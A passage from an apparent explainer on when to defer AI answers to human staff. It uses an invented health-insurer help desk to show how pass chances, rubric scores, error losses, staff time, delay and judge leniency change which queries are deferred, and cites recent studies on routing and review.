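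The formula also applies when the second answerer is a person. The shop can estimate A₂ from its random deferrals by checking whether staff reply well more often to emails where the model was confident. If staff struggle with the same emails as the model, as they might with an ambiguous warranty clause, deferring those emails costs $4 each and fixes few of them.

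## Compare which queries are deferred under each definition

Applying several definitions of utility to the same queries shows how much the definition matters. The shop's emails all have similar stakes, so this example uses a health insurer's help desk. The six queries and all their numbers are invented.

| Query | Pass chance, model / human | Rubric score, model / human | Loss if wrong | Human minutes |
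|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 | $5 | 4 |
| Refund exception | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.92 | $40 | 10 |
| Complaint reply | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.80 | $20 | 20 |
| Drug interaction | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.98 | $1,000 | 15 |
| Contract summary | 0.40 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.90 | $100 | 90 |
| Billing code | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.95 | $30 | 6 |

The pass chance is the chance that a careful grader would accept the answer, and the rubric score is the average share of rubric points it earns. The two can differ a lot. The model's drafts on refund exceptions cover most of the rubric, but 40% of them get something essential wrong, such as a deadline. Its complaint replies are often good enough to send but leave out items on the rubric. The minutes are the time needed to write an answer from scratch, which costs $1 per minute, and the model costs almost nothing to run.

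### Three deferrals allowed

Suppose staff can take over only three of the six queries. The desk could rank the queries by the gap in pass chance, by the gap in rubric score, or by the expected loss that deferring avoids, which is the gap in pass chance times the loss if wrong.

| Query | Gap in pass chance | Gap in rubric score | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 0.03 | 0.01 | $0.15 |
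| Refund exception | 0.30 | 0.07 | $12.00 |
| Complaint reply | 0.10 | 0.25 | $2.00 |
| Drug interaction | 0.06 | 0.04 | $60.00 |
| Contract summary | 0.45 | 0.15 | $45.00 |
| Billing code | 0.65 | 0.60 | $19.50 |
| Top three | Billing, contract, refund | Billing, complaint, contract | Drug, contract, billing |

When rubric scores replace pass chances, the complaint reply is deferred instead of the refund exception. An average score hides one essential mistake in a refund draft, as in the paracetamol example, while the complaint replies lose points for omissions that don't make them fail.

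Ranking by expected loss defers the drug question instead of the refund question. The human is only 6 points better on the drug question, but each point is worth $10, compared with 40 cents on the refund. The insurer doesn't need to know the exact loss on the drug question, because it ranks above the refund question at any loss over $200.

### Subtract the human's time

None of these rankings include staff time. With no cap on deferrals, the desk should defer a query whenever the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the staff time needed to handle it.

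| Query | Loss avoided | Human time | Net gain | Defer if the model's pass chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | $0.15 | $4 | −$3.85 | 0.18 |
| Refund exception | $12.00 | $10 | $2.00 | 0.65 |
| Complaint reply | $2.00 | $20 | −$18.00 | Never |
| Drug interaction | $60.00 | $15 | $45.00 | 0.965 |
| Contract summary | $45.00 | $90 | −$45.00 | Never |
| Billing code | $19.50 | $6 | $13.50 | 0.75 |

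The desk now defers the refund, the drug question and the billing code. It no longer defers the contract summary, because 90 minutes of work would avoid only $45 of expected loss.

The last column is the take-over threshold from earlier, h − w/(V + L), where V + L is the loss if the output is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same threshold for people who check fields that software has read from documents, and concludes that one confidence threshold can't suit fields whose errors cause different losses. If the threshold is zero or less, deferring is never worthwhile. For example, even if the model's contract summary were certain to be wrong, having a human write it would avoid only $85 of expected loss and cost $90.

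A fixed threshold can therefore imply very different prices for an error. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, a cascade sent items to a person when the model's confidence was below 0.9. The estimated cost on a typical task ranged from $31 to $625 per 1,000 items, depending on whether a human label cost 5 cents or $1. If people are always right, as the paper assumes, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only when an error costs ten times as much as a label, which is 50 cents with the 5-cent label and $10 with the $1 label.

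If the desk has both a price for time and a cap, it should defer the queries with the largest net gains, up to the cap, and stop sooner if the gain reaches zero. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this for classifiers in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. With a cap of two, the desk would defer the drug question and the billing code, and with a cap of five it would still defer only three queries. The proof assumes that deferring one query doesn't change the gain from deferring another, which is false if deferred queries wait in the same queue.

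The choice of which queries to defer changes again if staff would otherwise be idle, because using their time then costs nothing until it runs out. The desk could rank queries by loss avoided per minute, which is $4.00 for the drug question, $3.25 for the billing code, $1.20 for the refund and $0.50 for the contract. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that such a ranking is only a shortcut. If staff have exactly 111 minutes, the top three queries take 31 and leave too few for the contract. The desk then has time only for the complaint and the password, and avoids a total loss of $93.65. Skipping the refund leaves enough time for the contract and raises the total to $124.50.

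### Price the delay, or use a lenient judge

Suppose a deferred query waits 10 minutes in a queue before someone starts writing, and each minute of delay costs the insurer $0.50. For the refund query, 10 minutes of waiting and 10 minutes of writing add 0.50 × (10 + 10) = $10 to the cost of deferring.

Now suppose that delay is again left out, but the desk estimates the model's pass chances with a judge model that passes 20% of bad drafts. The refund's pass chance then appears to be 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22, so the loss avoided appears to be $8.80, which is less than the $10 of staff time.

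| Query | Net gain before | Delay cost | Net gain with delay | Apparent net gain with lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | −$3.85 | $7.00 | −$10.85 | −$3.90 |
| Refund exception | $2.00 | $10.00 | −$8.00 | −$1.20 |
| Complaint reply | −$18.00 | $15.00 | −$33.00 | −$19.20 |
| Drug interaction | $45.00 | $12.50 | $32.50 | $29.00 |
| Contract summary | −$45.00 | $50.00 | −$95.00 | −$57.00 |
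| Billing code | $13.50 | $8.00 | $5.50 | $9.30 |

Either change leaves only the drug question and the billing code deferred. If customers really are waiting, the desk is right to keep the refund with the model, because deferring it would waste $8. If the judge is lenient, keeping the refund with the model loses $2 each time, and the desk couldn't detect the mistake from its own figures.

Only the refund query switches, because it was close to break-even. It is no longer deferred once delay costs more than 10 cents a minute, or once the judge passes more than 12.5% of bad drafts. Making the judge equally lenient with human answers doesn't restore the deferral. The scores become 0.68 and 0.92, and the loss avoided appears to be $9.60, still below the $10 needed to break even.

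Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a distortion in the other direction. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of answers overall but measured a 9.3-point difference between two prompts where the reference rater found a 2.3-point difference.

### Let staff repair the contract summary

The examples so far assume that staff answer every deferred query from scratch. Suppose that for the contract summary they instead spend 10 minutes checking the model's draft, always notice when it is bad, and then spend 30 minutes repairing it. Their repairs succeed 85% of the time, the same rate as their answers from scratch.

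chance of a good summary = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.91

loss avoided = (0.91 − 0.40) × $100 = $51

staff time = $10 + 0.60 × $30 = $28

The net gain is $23, compared with a loss of $45 under take-over, so the contract summary is now worth handing over. If delay costs $0.50 a minute, the net gain falls to $4, but handing it over is still worthwhile.

It is optimistic to assume that staff catch every bad draft, but review is still worthwhile if they catch more than about 30% of them. The assumption that checking takes 10 minutes may be harder to defend, because the reviewer has to read the contract to notice a missing clause. Review is no longer worthwhile if checking takes more than 33 minutes.

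### What each choice is worth

The next table values each deferred set with the original pass chances and prices, and with delay unpriced.

| Rule | Deferred | Human minutes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest gaps in pass chance | Refund, contract, billing | 106 | −$29.50 |
| Three largest gaps in rubric score | Complaint, contract, billing | 116 | −$49.50 |
| Three largest expected losses avoided | Drug, contract, billing | 111 | $13.50 |
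| Loss avoided minus human time | Refund, drug, billing | 31 | $60.50 |
| Same, with the lenient judge | Drug, billing | 21 | $58.50 |
| Same, with an accurate judge and contract repairs | Refund, drug, billing, contract | 59 | $83.50 |

The two rankings by quality alone do worse than deferring all six queries for staff to take over, which would lose $6.35. Under those rankings, staff spend 90 minutes on the contract while the model answers the drug question. The lenient judge costs only $2. With other numbers a bad judge could easily cost more, but an insurer that has never priced staff time may gain more from doing so than from spending months improving its judge.

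### Published comparisons

Few researchers report which queries are deferred differently when the metric changes. Park and colleagues come closest. They prepared 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims and planted errors in half of them. One review queue ranked answers by the estimated risk that they were wrong. Another multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could correct that type of error and by how serious it was. With room for 144 reviews, the queues contained almost the same number of errors, about 142 and 144. But under the benchmark's rules, only about 43 of the errors in the risk-based queue were repairable, compared with about 102 in the other.

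The second queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The researchers set the repairability scores by hand for each type of error, and raising the inputs to those scores by 0.2 removed the advantage. So the study shows that the objective changes which errors people see, but not which objective is better.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Clinicians checked a model's account of each patient's successive treatments. To bring the remaining errors down to 5%, they had to review 82% of patients in random order, 62% if they started with the cases where the model was least confident, and 45% with the paper's own ordering. The model's confidence was a weak guide to errors because it depended mostly on the length of a patient's treatment history.

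The losses assigned to errors and reviews can greatly change how much is deferred. Yu and colleagues used a fixed classifier to predict which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. As the loss for missing a warm day rose from 1 to 500 times the loss for a review, the share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% to 44%. They also found that their learned estimator ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did but led to a higher loss per day (equivalent to 0.567 reviews, compared with 0.416), since ranking errors well is not enough if the estimated risks are inaccurate near the threshold.

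Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, report a similar shift between language models. Their router chooses among six models at each turn of a conversation. When they raised the weight on cost from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the share of turns sent to the largest model fell from 47.3% to 16.7% and then to 1.7%. The weight on cost can also change which router is best. In *LLMRouter*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the best router on general tasks when only quality counted ranked tenth of eleven under their heaviest cost weight. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) reports that small changes in threshold can also reverse the conclusion about a router when 20–40% of queries go to the large model.

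The evidence on scorers is more mixed. Garg and Sagtani's judge and exact-match scores gave very different gains from a larger model, as described earlier. In Feng and colleagues' tests of personalised routers, one router ranked first under a judge model playing each user but sixth with real users, though the test set had only eight sessions. But when Xue and colleagues retrained three routers on labels from one judge and tested them with a judge from another model family, their ranking stayed the same. Farinhas and colleagues likewise report that their translation cascade worked well when they replaced CometKiwi with quality estimators from the MetricX family.

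These last two results are more reassuring about comparisons between methods than about decisions on individual queries, because two judges can agree on which router is best and still disagree about whether a particular refund request should go to a person.

### A switching audit

The insurer should recompute the deferred set for its own queries under every scorer and price that someone at the company would seriously defend, list the queries whose deferral decision changes, and have people grade those first. The scorers could include the rubric score and a pass-or-fail judge run with both strict and lenient instructions, since Li found that this wording changes many labels. For prices, halving and doubling each estimate is a reasonable start.

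| Change | Deferred |
|---|---|
| None | Refund, drug, billing |
| Rubric scores in place of pass chances | Drug, billing |
| Judge passes 20% of bad drafts | Drug, billing |
| Delay costs $0.50 a minute | Drug, billing |
| All losses halved | Drug, billing |
| All losses doubled | Refund, drug, billing; contract breaks even |
| Staff repair the contract draft | Refund, drug, billing, contract |

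Only the refund and the contract are deferred under one definition but not another. For refunds, people should grade a sample of model drafts and staff replies, as in the shop's audit. For contracts, timing reviewers and counting the bad drafts they catch matter more than grading.

The audit can also prevent unnecessary grading. The two scorers disagree strongly about the complaint reply, but grading more complaints would not help, because 20 minutes of staff time costs as much as the whole loss from a bad reply. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a related method for coding public comments, in which four models label each comment and may revise their labels after seeing the others'. People then review the comments on which the models still disagree. A deferral audit can be narrower, because people need to review only the disagreements that change the decision.

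The list should also include queries that could switch because their pass chances are estimated from small samples. With 100 graded model answers and 100 graded human answers about drug interactions, the 6-point gap is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Deferring is worthwhile only if the gap exceeds 1.5 points, so the drug question could still switch, although it never did in the table. About 180 answers of each kind would probably be enough to rule that out. The refund question would need about 500 of each to distinguish its 30-point gap from the 25-point threshold for deferring.

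If there are equal numbers of drug and refund queries, the drug answers should come first, because $45 is at stake per drug query and only $2 per refund query. Each chance of passing should also be estimated from several drafts per query, since Lai and colleagues found that which model appears best often changes from one sample to the next.

The insurer shouldn't use the graded switching cases to estimate its judge's overall accuracy, because that estimate, like the shop's audit, needs a representative sample. For one of Crayton's prompts, the reference rater confirmed 67% of the scorer's positive labels in a sample with extra hard cases, but 96% in a balanced one. The insurer therefore still needs a random sample of all queries. That sample can also reveal mistakes that every scorer misses, such as drug advice that ignores a patient's other prescriptions, which would never make a query switch.

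If refunds are still near break-even after grading, the insurer can stop grading them, because deferring a refund gains 40 cents if the true gap is 26 points and loses 40 cents if it is 24.
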